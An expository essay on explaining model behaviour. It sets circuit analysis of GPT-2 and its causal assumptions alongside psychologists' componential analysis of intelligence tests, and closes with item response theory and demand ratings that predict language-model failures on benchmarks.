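Their indirect-object experiments used pairs of prompts that differed only in which name was repeated. They took the outputs of a set of heads at the last token of one prompt and inserted them into the model's run on the other. The swap succeeded if the model then preferred the first prompt's answer. A set "suffices" if the swap succeeds on more than a chosen share of pairs, such as 90%, and the circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest set that suffices. For GPT-2 small, the circuit size is three. This is consistent with the 26 heads in the earlier circuit, because here the rest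 of the network keeps running and the three heads only have to carry the answer at the end.

A researcher needs only one example, which He and colleagues call a witness, to show that some set of three heads suffices. She can search for it however she likes, then test her best candidates on fresh prompts. Once one passes, it doesn't matter how many others fail. To show that no smaller set suffices, she has to rule out all 144 single heads and all 10,296 pairs, since any one that sufficed would make the claim false.

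For a single candidate set with a true success rate q, a threshold τ and an accepted error rate α, the average number of experiments needed is at least:

n = ln(1/α) / [q ln(q/τ) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − τ))]

With a threshold of 90% and an error rate of 5%, a set that succeeds 95% of the time needs at least about 180 experiments, while one that succeeds 91% of the time needs over 5,200. A gap to the threshold that is five times smaller therefore requires roughly 25 to 30 times as many experiments.

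He and colleagues then tested seven newer models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims that some small set suffices, using between 32 and about 45,000 experiments for each. Ruling out each head on its own took about 1,000 experiments per model. Ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000, only about two per pair, because most pairs fall far short of the threshold.

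Researchers more often test all their candidates on the same prompts and report the best score, which is partly luck. With 100 prompts, this approach accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point. The method from He et al. accepted none in 3,600 trials.

The results also show that models with similar accuracy can need circuits of different sizes, so circuit size isn't just another measure of accuracy. Five models with GPT-2 small's architecture, trained in the same way from different random starting points, each needed two heads, while GPT-2 small needed three, although all six were 98.9–99.8% accurate. Three related models that recalled capital cities with at least 99.9% accuracy needed three, two and three heads, in order of size. But these guarantees cover only prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, so certifying a circuit on a dozen templates doesn't show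 that it works on a new one.

### Scores and assumptions

Lin and Liu argue that no validation score can replace stating the assumptions behind a causal claim. They list three assumptions for experiments that overwrite activations: the chosen parts must account for every pathway that matters, the edit must not open a dormant pathway, and the measure must capture the behaviour of interest. A circuit can score well even when any of these is false. GPT-2's backup heads violate the first, the network with three activations described earlier violates the second, and the logit difference may violate the third because it ignores every token except two names.

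They want researchers who make a causal claim to say so in the abstract, explain how their evidence singles out the cause, list their assumptions, test at least one and say what would change if that assumption failed. They borrow this practice from econometrics, where it has made clear what people disagree about, though it has not ended the disagreements. Their audit is sometimes harsh. Wang and colleagues ran a completeness test that could have falsified their claims, and their circuit failed it, but the audit records no such test.

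The best reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues set out this view after presenting their own evidence against uniqueness. If a circuit lets someone predict and control the model, it may not matter that another circuit works equally well. They point out that Wu, Geiger and colleagues defended their swaps against Makelov and colleagues partly on these grounds. Chen and colleagues likewise regard the circuits they found as meaningful and causally relevant. Rival explanations may also be compatible. According to Lan and colleagues, a third study found that the conflicting explanations from Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. were both partly correct.

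This reply is reasonable as long as researchers say what they want to predict or control, and then check that they can. Someone who wants to stop GPT-2 from choosing the right name can use either of Chen and colleagues' circuits, since removing either one reduces the model to guessing. Someone who knew only about the three name movers and disabled those would have failed, because the backup heads would have kept the behaviour almost intact.

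## What did psychologists find when they split intelligence tests into component processes?

In the 1970s, some psychologists used response times to try to infer the steps people took to answer intelligence test questions, much as you can tell Cummins's first two multiplying machines apart by timing them. They relied on timing because they couldn't switch off parts of the people they tested and see how their answers changed, as researchers can with GPT-2.

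Until then, most research on intelligence had compared people's scores. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarised this pattern with a general factor, *g*. But the pattern doesn't show how anyone answers a question. According to Ellingsen and Engle's *Cognitive Approaches to Intelligence*, researchers using the older approach asked whether people answer correctly, while those using the newer one asked how people answer and why some do better. But a method could be very good at showing how people answer and still explain little about why some do better.

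### Letter names and verbal ability

Earl Hunt and his colleagues began with existing laboratory tasks. In one, a person sees two letters and decides whether they match. T and T look the same, but T and t match only in name, so the person has to retrieve the names from memory. If someone takes 450 milliseconds to recognise a physical match and 525 to recognise a name match, psychologists treat the extra 75 milliseconds as the time needed to retrieve a name.

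Hunt's group compared these times with scores on verbal ability tests. People with shorter times tended to have higher scores, with correlations of about −0.3. This way of looking for the processes behind intelligence became known as the cognitive-correlates approach.

A correlation of −0.3 means that retrieval time accounts for about 9% of the variation in verbal scores. Of two people picked at random, the one who retrieved names faster would have the higher score about 60% of the time. Researchers can get a stronger correlation by correcting for unreliable measurements and for samples in which people have unusually similar abilities. Sternberg (2022), in *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence*, considers such corrections hypothetical, because no single range of ability is correct.

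The subtraction also assumes that the two judgements differ by exactly one step and the steps happen one after another. Suppose retrieving a name takes 200 milliseconds but runs alongside a visual comparison that takes 300. Removing the retrieval would then save no time, so the subtraction would give it a duration of zero.

Researchers can misidentify the process behind a reliable correlation. Arthur Jensen measured how quickly people chose between simple responses, and took this as an indirect measure of how fast their nerves conduct signals. Average reaction times correlate with intelligence, from about −0.22 in the simplest tasks to −0.40 when people choose among eight responses. But Ellingsen and Engle report that a person's slowest responses predict intelligence better than their fastest ones, which we would not expect if nerve speed explained the correlation. Several research groups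 attribute the slow responses to lapses of attention. In one study, a measure of how many very slow responses people gave correlated at −0.71 with intelligence.

### Taking analogies apart

Sternberg instead started with questions from intelligence tests and tried to list every step people need to answer them. He called this method componential analysis, and it also became known as the cognitive-components approach. Sternberg (1987) recalls in *This Week's Citation Classic* that he had struggled to find a way to study the subject until a publisher asked him to write a guide to the Miller Analogies Test.

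Sternberg (1983), in *Components of Individual Differences in Human Intelligence*, illustrates the steps with the analogy "lawyer is to client as doctor is to (a) medicine or (b) sick person":

- Encoding: recognise each word and recall facts about it that might matter.
- Inference: work out how the first two words are related. A lawyer provides professional services to a client.
- Mapping: find what links the two halves. Lawyers and doctors both provide professional services.
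- Application: use the first relation to generate an ideal answer for "doctor", such as "patient".
- Response: give the answer, for example by pressing a button.

The full theory also has steps for comparing the options with the ideal answer and for deciding whether the better option, here "sick person", is close enough.

To estimate how long each step takes, Sternberg needed analogies that required different amounts of each. Some of his analogies used pictures of people who differed in height, weight, sex and the colour of their clothes, so he could control how many features changed from one picture to the next. He could also show part of an analogy in advance. The person studied it, pressed a button when ready, and then saw the rest, so the second response time left out the steps already completed. He then fitted a regression:

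T(i) = c + b₁n₁(i) + b₂n₂(i) + …

T(i) is the average response time for items of type i, n₁(i) is the number of times these items require the first step, and b₁ is the estimated time to do that step once. The other terms are defined the same way for the other steps. The regression constant, c, is the part of the response time that doesn't vary with item type. Sternberg took it to be mostly the time people need to prepare and press a button, so he didn't expect to learn anything about reasoning from it.

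The equations fitted well. In the first experiments, 16 Stanford students averaged 1.42 seconds on picture analogies and 2.42 seconds on verbal ones, and another 24 averaged 6.58 seconds on geometric ones. R², the share of the variation between item types that the model accounts for, was 0.92 for picture analogies, 0.86 for verbal ones and 0.80 for geometric ones. The remaining variation was too regular to be chance, so the list of steps was not completely right.

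Work on syllogisms produced even better fits. In these problems, people read two statements, such as "all A are B" and "*x* is an A", and decide whether *x* must be a B. Sternberg (1980), in *Claims, Counterclaims, and Components*, reports that a model he developed with Guyote had an R² of 0.95–0.97 for the answers people chose and 0.84–0.88 for how long they took.

A good fit of this kind may require very little information about the people. In another experiment, Sternberg and Michael Gardner used analogies of animal names, such as "tiger is to chimpanzee as wolf is to", with raccoon, camel, monkey and leopard as the options. They used an existing map, which placed mammals by size, ferocity and humanness, to predict how people would rank the options. Their model assumed that people find an animal less attractive as an answer the further it is from where the ideal answer would be on the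 map. With a single adjustable number, the model accounted for 97% of the variation in the group's choices on analogies, and for 98–99% on two related tasks.

### The constant that Sternberg meant to discard

The students in the first analogy experiments also took ordinary reasoning tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Those who solved the analogies faster tended to score higher, with correlations between solution time and test score of about −0.4 to −0.6. Sternberg hoped that the times for inference, mapping and application would account for this relationship. Some of these times correlated with the test scores, but most of the relationship came from the regression constant.

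In an imaginary example, two people solve problems that require one, two or three steps. For a problem with k steps, person A takes 500 + 200k milliseconds and person B takes 900 + 200k milliseconds.

| Steps | Person A (ms) | Person B (ms) | Difference (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 1,100 | 400 |
| 2 | 900 | 1,300 | 400 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 1,500 | 400 |

The step model fits both people's times exactly, and it fits their average time, 700 + 200k, with an R² of 1. But the steps explain none of the difference between them, because each step takes both people 200 milliseconds. B is slower only because B's constant is 400 milliseconds larger. If A also scores higher on a reasoning test, only the constant could be related to the difference in scores.

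Person C takes 500 + 400k milliseconds. C and B both take 1,300 milliseconds on two-step problems, so they can't be distinguished by their times on those problems alone. But C is slower than A by 200 milliseconds on the easiest problems and by 600 on the hardest. In this case the steps do explain why C is slower than A.

Response times can therefore vary between items and between people, and a model may explain one kind of variation without the other. In the table, 40% of the variation in the six times is between problems with different numbers of steps, and 60% is between A and B. Averaging A's and B's times removes that 60% before anyone fits the model, so the R² of 1 for the average times doesn't reflect it. Sternberg's R² values of 0.80–0.92 were also for group averages.

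Sternberg explains the distinction in his 1980 article. Researchers identify components from variation between test items, and factors such as *g* from differences between people. In a group of identical people, they could therefore still find components but would find no factors.

### Why the constant mattered

By 1983 Sternberg had two explanations for the result. The first is that the constant includes anything that takes the same time on every item. That covers pressing a button, but also deciding how to approach the problem and keeping track of progress. If B spends the extra 400 milliseconds choosing a strategy for each problem, the regression still includes that time in "response", so the constant would partly measure reasoning.

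A later finding complicates this explanation. Sternberg reports that more intelligent people spend relatively more time planning before they start a problem, and relatively less planning along the way. If they also spent more time planning overall, the hidden planning time would make their constants longer, but in the analogy experiments better reasoners had shorter constants.

Sternberg's other explanation is that the estimates for the reasoning steps were unreliable. The time for a step comes from differences between response times, so it contains the errors in all of them. Unreliable measurements weaken correlations in a predictable way:

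observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Suppose inference time and the constant each have a true correlation of −0.6 with a reasoning test, and the test has a reliability of 0.9. If the constant also has a reliability of 0.9, its observed correlation will be −0.54. If inference time has a reliability of only 0.3, its observed correlation will be −0.31, and the constant will wrongly look much more important than inference time.

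Sternberg and Gardner tested these explanations by collecting far more data. Each of 24 Yale students solved 2,880 items and took the ordinary tests, which together took about 25 hours. The items were analogies, series to complete and things to classify, with a wider range of difficulty than before. Sternberg and Gardner combined inference, mapping and application into one score to make the estimates more reliable.

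| | First analogy experiments | Study with Gardner |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to average response times (R²) | 0.80 to 0.92 | 0.49 to 0.94, median 0.67 |
| Inference, mapping and application against reasoning tests | Some significant correlations | −0.50 to −0.70 |
| Constant against reasoning tests | Source of most of the relationship | −0.01 to −0.39, none significant |

The reasoning steps now correlated with the reasoning tests, as the theory had predicted. The steps were therefore more informative about the people tested, even though the model fit the items less closely than before. The R² values are not strictly comparable, because the study used different items.

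The new result doesn't completely settle the matter. With only 24 students, a correlation has to reach about −0.40 to be significant, and the correlation for the analogies constant was −0.39. Sternberg's 2022 article still lists the original result among the main problems with his approach and doesn't discuss the later correlations.

### Better reasoners were not faster at everything

In the early analogy studies, better reasoners spent longer than others on encoding. Ellingsen and Engle report that these reasoners were faster at the steps that followed. Sternberg's interpretation is that taking in the terms carefully at the start let them work with the terms more quickly afterwards.

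Total response times would have hidden this. Someone who spends 100 milliseconds more on encoding and 300 less on later steps just looks 200 milliseconds faster. The finding is one of the clearest gains from splitting up the task, since nobody could have deduced it from the structure of an analogy. But it is less secure than the general result that better reasoners solve analogies faster, because only some of the correlations between encoding and reasoning scores in the study with Gardner were significant.

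### What an item requires and what a score predicts

The psychologist Susan Embretson introduced terms for the two kinds of evidence in 1983. Construct representation concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that people use to solve an item. Nomothetic span concerns how test scores relate to other measures of differences between people, so correlations with other tests are evidence about it. In *Construct Validity and Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*, Yang and Embretson list suitable evidence for construct representation, such as experiments that change item features, mathematical models of performance and eye-movement studies.

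For persons A and B, the construct representation is simple, since every problem requires k steps of 200 milliseconds each. But we can't infer from this which of them will do better on a vocabulary test. Likewise, someone who rates what each benchmark question demands of a language model may still be unable to say why one model scores higher than another.

Conversely, a test may predict other scores very well even though nobody knows what people do to answer it. Sternberg points out that a supposed test of verbal reasoning might turn out to be mostly a vocabulary test once someone analyses the steps. Studying the items can correct a mistaken belief about what a test measures, even if it doesn't explain who scores well on it.

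Embretson (1996) expected that changing what test items require would also change what the scores predict. Her paper, *Cognitive Design Principles and the Successful Performer*, compares two tests in which people match an unfolded shape with the solid object it would make. In the older test, people can often rule out wrong answers by comparing features in words, without imagining the folding. Embretson's new test prevents this shortcut. She gave each test to a separate group of about 90 students, along with eight other tests of spatial and verbal ability, and concluded that the new design substantially reduced the role of verbal ability.

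The simple correlations hardly show this. She measured the verbal skill that people would need for the shortcut with one of the eight tests, which involves translating symbols into language. Scores on that test correlated 0.44 with the new spatial test and 0.41 with the old one, so the conclusion depends on her statistical model, which separates this skill from spatial ability. She has more direct evidence that the new items leave less room for verbal strategies, which comes from the items themselves and from models of their difficulty.

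Some experiments study items and people together. Ellingsen and Engle describe one in which people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears. This is easy if the word "red" is in red ink but hard if it is in blue, because people read the word automatically. Response times correlate with intelligence only when the word and the ink conflict, which suggests that the ability to suppress an automatic response is related to intelligence. This is better evidence than a single correlation, because anything the two conditions share, such as seeing the word and speaking, can't by itself explain why only one of them correlates with intelligence. But people's times probably also differ more in the harder condition, which would make a correlation easier to detect there.

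### A method that could confirm random theories

An earlier attempt to find mental operations had failed for a different reason. J. P. Guilford proposed that intelligence consists of 120 separate abilities, later 180, one for each combination of a mental operation, a type of content and a type of product. One of them is the ability to understand relations between figures, which people would use in geometric analogies. Guilford supported the theory with factor analysis, which uses a smaller number of factors to describe the correlations among many tests. A test's loading on a factor measures how strongly the two are related.

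The correlations don't determine a unique set of loadings. Imagine two tests with a correlation of about 0.38. Both of these solutions reproduce it (the numbers in each pair are the loadings on the first and second factors):

| Test | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.80, 0 | 0.48, 0.64 |
| Analogies | 0.48, 0.64 | 0.80, 0 |

In the first solution, vocabulary depends on one ability, and analogies require that ability plus another. In the second, analogies depend on one ability, and vocabulary requires that ability plus another. To calculate the correlation between the two tests, we multiply their loadings on each factor and add the results. Both solutions give 0.80 × 0.48 + 0 × 0.64 = 0.384, so the data can't show which one is correct. Moving between solutions like these is called rotation.

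Guilford used "Procrustean" rotation, which turns the factors until they match a chosen theory as closely as possible. Horn, and later Horn and Knapp, showed that with this method random data could fit Guilford's theory well, and random theories could fit his data equally well. As Sternberg notes, this meant that the support for Guilford's theory was much weaker than it had seemed, though it did not prove the theory wrong.

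In 1980 Sternberg argued that componential analysis has no rotation problem. That is correct as long as the items vary the steps independently, because the regression then has only one best solution. But if every item that requires one more inference also requires one more mapping, researchers can't tell how much time each step takes. And if every item requires a step exactly once, they can't separate its time from the regression constant. Researchers can fix either problem by designing better items, whereas Guilford could not have determined which rotation to choose by collecting more scores on the same tests.

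### Are the components basic?

In his 1980 article, Sternberg replied to 16 commentators, who disagreed with each other almost as much as with him. Several thought he had proposed too many kinds of component, and others too few. He said the number of categories was largely a matter of taste.

Hunt and Allan Collins objected that the components were unopened "black boxes". For example, the term "inference" names a step in which people work out how two things are related, but doesn't explain how they do it. Sternberg replied that no level of analysis is uniquely elementary. Researchers can always divide a component further, so anyone who refuses to accept unanalysed parts will never finish. He aimed for a useful number of components per task, more than one or two but fewer than twenty or thirty.

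This is a fair defence of components as a description, but a description whose parts are nearly as complicated as the whole explains little, as Cummins's standard for functional analysis implies. By 2022 Sternberg largely agreed, writing that inference must itself be a complex process because people need to know which information to use and which to ignore. One way to specify what happens inside a component is to write a program that carries out the steps. Carpenter, Just and Shell did this for Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of shapes, and their simulation solved the problems reasonably well.

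Daniel Keating complained that Sternberg's theory could accommodate almost any finding and was therefore either "brilliantly integrative or insufficiently specific". Sternberg admitted that his general framework needed more detail, but pointed out that its particular claims could fail, for instance if researchers couldn't isolate one of the proposed steps. He also said his first theory of a task was rarely right. He would revise it after looking at the errors and at what people said they were doing, then test the new version on different people and tasks.

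Another commentator doubted that the same components occur in different tasks. Guyote and Sternberg had matched syllogisms of the form "All A are B" with others of the form "If A then B". People got 82% of the first kind right and 83% of the second, and took 13.38 and 13.51 seconds on average. This is good evidence that they solve both kinds in the same way, but the two kinds are too similar to show how wide a range of tasks shares the same components.

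In 2022 Sternberg went further than most of these critics, arguing that psychologists don't agree on what a basic process is and that no experiment could show a process to be basic even if they found one. Correlations can't identify one either, because almost any cognitive task correlates at 0.1 to 0.4 with intelligence tests, which leaves "too many winners". Douglas Detterman had proposed a stricter standard, that a task measuring the process behind *g* should correlate at 0.80 or more with intelligence tests. Average reaction times fall far short of this, but the standard may be impossible to meet because intelligence tests correlate at only about 0.80 with each other.

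Sternberg also recognised a circularity in his own research. He and Hunt had wanted to improve on intelligence tests by explaining the processes behind them, but they judged the importance of each process by its correlation with those same tests. If a test misses part of intelligence, this method will reject any process that contributes only to the missing part. Sternberg has a stake in this argument because his broader theory of intelligence includes creative and practical abilities, but the circularity exists whether or not that theory is right.

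He still thinks that studying processes is productive, even if the search for basic ones is not. De Boeck and colleagues, cited in *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* (Birney and Beckmann, 2022), offer a different diagnosis. They argue that splitting reasoning tasks into components showed early promise but that researchers dropped it, partly because factor analysis came to dominate the field. The study with Gardner gives this view some support. After 25 hours of testing per person, the reasoning steps did correlate with reasoning scores, which suggests that the disappointing first result was partly due to poor measurement. More testing could not have shown that the steps were basic, but a larger study could have established whether they explain why some people reason better than others.

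## Does rating what each question demands explain why a model fails it?

Sternberg predicted how long people take to solve an analogy from the steps it requires. Researchers can similarly predict whether a language model will get a question right. They list what each question demands, such as a certain amount of logic or knowledge of chemistry, and compare these demands with the model's right and wrong answers. But the demands come from the questions, so the result may describe the test better than it describes the model.

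### Difficulty and ability on one scale

A raw score depends on both how good a model is and how hard the test was. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, separates the two. It starts from a table of right and wrong answers and estimates an ability θ for each test-taker and a difficulty b for each item. In its simplest version, the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

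A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. A common extension multiplies ability minus difficulty (θ − b) by the item's discrimination, which measures how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Another sets a minimum probability of a correct answer to account for lucky guesses.

This gives each item a difficulty but no reason for it, and gives no difficulty at all for an item that nobody has tried. The linear logistic test model, which Gerhard Fischer proposed in 1973, predicts difficulty from the item's features:

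b = w₀ + w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

q₁ is the amount of the first feature in the item, and w₁ is how much each unit of it adds to the difficulty. Suppose the features are the number of reasoning steps and the number of negations, and the estimated weights give a difficulty of b = −2 + 0.5 × steps + 1.5 × negations. Model A has an ability of 1.5 and model B has 0.5.

| Question | Difficulty | Model A | Model B |
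|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps, no negation | −1.0 | 92% | 82% |
| 2 steps, 1 negation | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 4 steps, 1 negation (new) | 1.5 | 50% | 27% |

The last row is a real prediction, since neither model has seen such a question. But the features don't explain why A beats B. The weights are the same for both models, so A's odds of success are 2.7 times B's on every question. If B were unusually bad at negation, the formula couldn't represent that.

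### What makes an MMLU question hard?

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, applied these ideas to the results of 1,000 open models on all 14,042 questions in MMLU. They estimated each question's difficulty, then tried to predict it from nine features that software can compute from the wording. These include the length of the longest chain of logical operations, the rarity of the words, the share of words that are names, and the amount of negation.

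The nine features explained 3.57% of the variance in difficulty. The table shows how well they and other predictors did in cross-validation, which tests each predictor on questions it was not fitted to.

| Predictor | Variance in difficulty explained (%) |
|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.6 |
| Nine text features | 3.3 |
| Eight features of the answer options | 6.8 |
| Text and option features together | 8.1 |
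| Sentence encoder | 12.7 |
| Subject label | 13.5 |
| Sentence encoder and subject label | 16.0 |

A question's subject, one of 57, was therefore about four times as informative as the nine features. Noise in the difficulty estimates can't explain this, because estimates from two random halves of the models correlated at 0.99. Paquin and Jain conclude that no method could recover most of the difficulty from the text. That claim is too strong for their evidence, which is the score of one sentence encoder, a network that turns text into a list of numbers. A system that could solve the questions might judge their difficulty much better.

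Still, a question's difficulty depends partly on which models answer it and what language it is in. When Paquin and Jain estimated difficulty separately from 99 early models and 606 recent ones, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.83. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 models the same 250 maths problems in 11 languages. The difficulty rankings in two languages correlated at only 0.50 on average, with 0.72 for German and Russian but 0.19 for French and Telugu. The arithmetic is the same in every language, so a list of the reasoning each problem requires could not have predicted these differences. Some may come from poor translations, and others from how much of each language was in the models' training data.

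### One ability or two?

The audit's more ambitious claim is that MMLU combines separable abilities and that its overall score mainly measures the retrieval of facts. To test for separate abilities, Paquin and Jain estimated two for each model, one for science and mathematics questions and one for the rest. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.965 across models, and the analysis nearly ruled out a correlation above 0.99. So the abilities are not identical, but they share 93% of their variance, and for 83.5% of the models they were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other.

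Giving each model two ability scores instead of one also improved predictions of about 700,000 answers that Paquin and Jain had held back. The improvement was statistically clear but tiny, multiplying the probability given to a typical answer by about 1.0003. A single score describes most models almost as well as two. There are exceptions, such as Qwen2-72B, whose ability in science and mathematics was 0.88 standard deviations above its other ability.

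The practical effect of using one number is also uncertain. Eleven of the top 50 models on the whole benchmark fell out of the top 50 on science and mathematics, but about as many dropped out when Paquin and Jain used random groups of 19 subjects. Even a clear split between the two groups of subjects would not be a split between reasoning and retrieval because, as they acknowledge, college biology counts as science but requires a lot of recall, while formal logic falls in the other group.

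Paquin and Jain were more careful with another result. Better models seemed to lose more accuracy as questions required longer chains of reasoning, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and sensitivity to chain length. But weak models already score near 25% on four-option questions, which is what guessing would give, so they can't fall much further. When Paquin and Jain simulated models with no such difference in sensitivity, they got a correlation of −0.90, so the test format alone could have produced the original result. Once they included the guessing rate in the formula, a much smaller effect remained.

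### Giving each model several abilities

Cognitive-diagnosis models give each test-taker a profile of abilities instead of a single number. A table called a Q-matrix lists which abilities each item requires. In one standard version, a test-taker who has every required ability answers correctly unless they slip, and anyone else has to guess. The table below assumes a 10% chance of slipping and a 25% chance of guessing correctly. Its last two columns show the success rates of two imaginary models, each with only one of the abilities.

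| Question | Arithmetic needed | Negation needed | Model with arithmetic | Model with negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these equals 17 × 6? | Yes | No | 90% | 25% |
| Which of these is not a mammal? | No | Yes | 25% | 90% |
| Which of these is not a multiple of 7? | Yes | Yes | 25% | 25% |

Both models average 47% but have opposite profiles, a difference the linear logistic test model could not have detected. The quality of a profile, however, depends on the table that assigns abilities to questions. If every question needed both abilities, nobody could separate them, just as Sternberg could not have timed two steps separately if they always occurred together. A model that had memorised the answer to the third question would also appear to have abilities it lacks. One safeguard would be to adapt Hewitt and Liang's control task by assigning abilities to questions at random. If the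 random table predicted new answers as well as the original, the original ability labels would not improve the predictions.

Newer versions use machine learning to estimate the profiles, but few have been used to evaluate AI, according to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). One exception is Liu and colleagues (2023), which used a yes-or-no table of skills to diagnose machine-learning algorithms. It estimates each system's abilities from the results of a whole group, so adding new systems can change those estimates.

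### Eighteen ratings for every question

In a study separate from the one on negation, Zhou and colleagues replaced yes and no with levels from 0 to 5. Their system, ADeLe, uses 18 rubrics, each describing the levels of one demand with three example questions per level. Eleven cover cognitive demands, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover atypicality, which is how unlikely a question is to have appeared in books or online, and volume, which is how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each question also has an unguessability score, the chance that a guess would be wrong.

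The levels are meant to be comparable across rubrics. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten could answer a level 2 question, one in a hundred a level 3 question, and so on. A well-known test asks where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. That question might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 900, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with their consensus (0.86 on an index where 0.7 is considered good). GPT-4o therefore probably applies the rubrics as people do, but this agreement doesn't show that a language model has to do what a rubric describes to answer the question.

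Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the questions, from Babbage-002, which got 10% right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84%. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they looked at each level in turn and kept only questions on which no other demand was higher. They fitted a falling curve to the success rates and defined ability as the level at which success drops to 50%. (In practice they calculate the area under the curve, which is usually about the same.)

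For example, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on 3,785 questions, 62% of which it answered correctly. Repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times would cut its accuracy to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. This is an advantage over a benchmark score, which anyone can change by choosing easier or harder questions. The ability estimate also doesn't depend on how other models perform, though it does depend somewhat on which demands tend to occur together in the questions.

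The ratings also help check benchmarks. A set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also requires considerable ability on most of the other scales, so a model might fail it for many reasons. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty. Among the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on size, while models trained to reason at length did better at logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds. The last result is less certain because only about 300 questions tested it.

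### How much do the ratings predict?

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a question's 19 scores whether the model would answer correctly. They compared it with a classifier that used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the question's words, and with a version of Llama-3.1-8B they trained to make the same prediction from the full text.

They then tried removing atypicality, volume and unguessability, which are neither cognitive demands nor areas of knowledge, and tried using only those three. For the version that *Nature* published in 2026, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues added a much simpler baseline, in which GPT-4o rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

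| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 scores | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Without atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One rating of general difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

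On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the trained Llama model. They had an advantage on new benchmarks, where the word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. The classifier that used embeddings had presumably learned which topics a model tended to get wrong in the old benchmarks, which didn't help on the new ones. Predictions based on the ratings were also well calibrated, so when the classifier gave a model a 70% chance of success, it succeeded about 70% of the time. Someone could use such predictions to send each question to a model likely to answer it correctly, or to stop a model from attempting questions it will probably get wrong.

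The three non-cognitive scores alone provided 71% of the improvement over guessing on familiar tasks and 58% on new benchmarks, yet removing them reduced the improvement very little. Atypicality and volume rise with the cognitive demands, so each group of scores can largely replace the other, and these tests can't show which group explains the failures. A model may fail an unusual, long question because it requires difficult reasoning, because nothing like it appeared in training, or because its length allows more chances to make a mistake.

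On new benchmarks, a single rating of general difficulty from 1 to 5 predicted model failures with an AUROC of 0.699, compared with 0.747 for all 19 scores. The single rating therefore provided about four fifths of the scores' improvement over guessing (0.5), which means that most of their predictive power there comes from models failing hard questions. Using all 19 scores does improve prediction, but much less than a comparison with word embeddings would suggest.

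GPT-4o rated the questions and was also the easiest of the 15 models to predict, so its ratings might have reflected its own chances of answering correctly. Zhou and colleagues checked this by having DeepSeek-V3 rate the questions instead. GPT-4o was still the easiest model to predict, and the average AUROC on familiar tasks was almost the same, at 0.835.

### Are these causal explanations?

In the 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues claim that ADeLe makes causal explanation possible. They imagine a model with four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0 of those abilities. They predict that the model will fail, and they explain the failure by its second ability, which is at level 2 when the question demands level 4.

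This explanation assumes that a strong ability can't make up for a weak one. Zhou and colleagues tested a simple way to combine the abilities that allows us to check this assumption. For each demand d and ability a, they calculate a chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

In the example, the four chances are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. If the weakest ability decides the outcome, the model has a 12% chance and will probably fail. But the formula that Zhou and colleagues found most accurate takes a kind of average over all n chances:

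P(correct) = [(p₁^0.25 + p₂^0.25 + …) / n]^4

Without the term for guessing, this gives the model a 57% chance of success. The formula is crude, and its percentages are not well calibrated. It had an AUROC of 0.757 on familiar tasks, against 0.839 for the trained classifier, which uses the demands but not the ability profile. Zhou and colleagues compared only three kinds of average in detail, so a model's weakest ability might still decide the outcome on some questions. But an explanation that attributes a failure to a single ability needs evidence that the others could not have compensated for it.

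Explaining a failure also requires changing one demand while leaving the others alone. But in the 16,108 existing questions, many demands rise and fall together, and some pairs correlate above 0.8. To separate them, researchers could write pairs of questions that match in chemistry, wording and length, except that one requires an extra inference. If accuracy fell by the predicted amount on the questions with the extra inference, they would have good evidence that this inference causes failures.

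Doing the same for an ability is much harder. Nobody can directly raise a model's logical reasoning from 2 to 4, because the number summarises its past successes and doesn't refer to any part of the network. More training might raise it, but would also change many other things. Saying that the model fails a level 4 question because its ability is 2 is therefore close to saying that it usually fails questions like this one. ADeLe is still informative, because its profiles hold up when the mix of questions changes and its demand ratings help predict failures on benchmarks outside the classifier's training data.

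ADeLe's ratings are therefore most useful as a strong baseline for testing proposed explanations. If a circuit supposedly explains why a model fails certain questions, its activity should predict those failures better than a classifier that has seen only the 19 scores and the model's past results. But the ratings can't replace the circuit, since Cummins's two machines, which multiply by different methods, would have the same profile.

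Researchers improved Llama-3.1's handling of negation by cutting off some attention blocks, without changing what the questions demanded. A new ability profile could have recorded the improvement, but the researchers could not have used the old one to work out which blocks to cut off.

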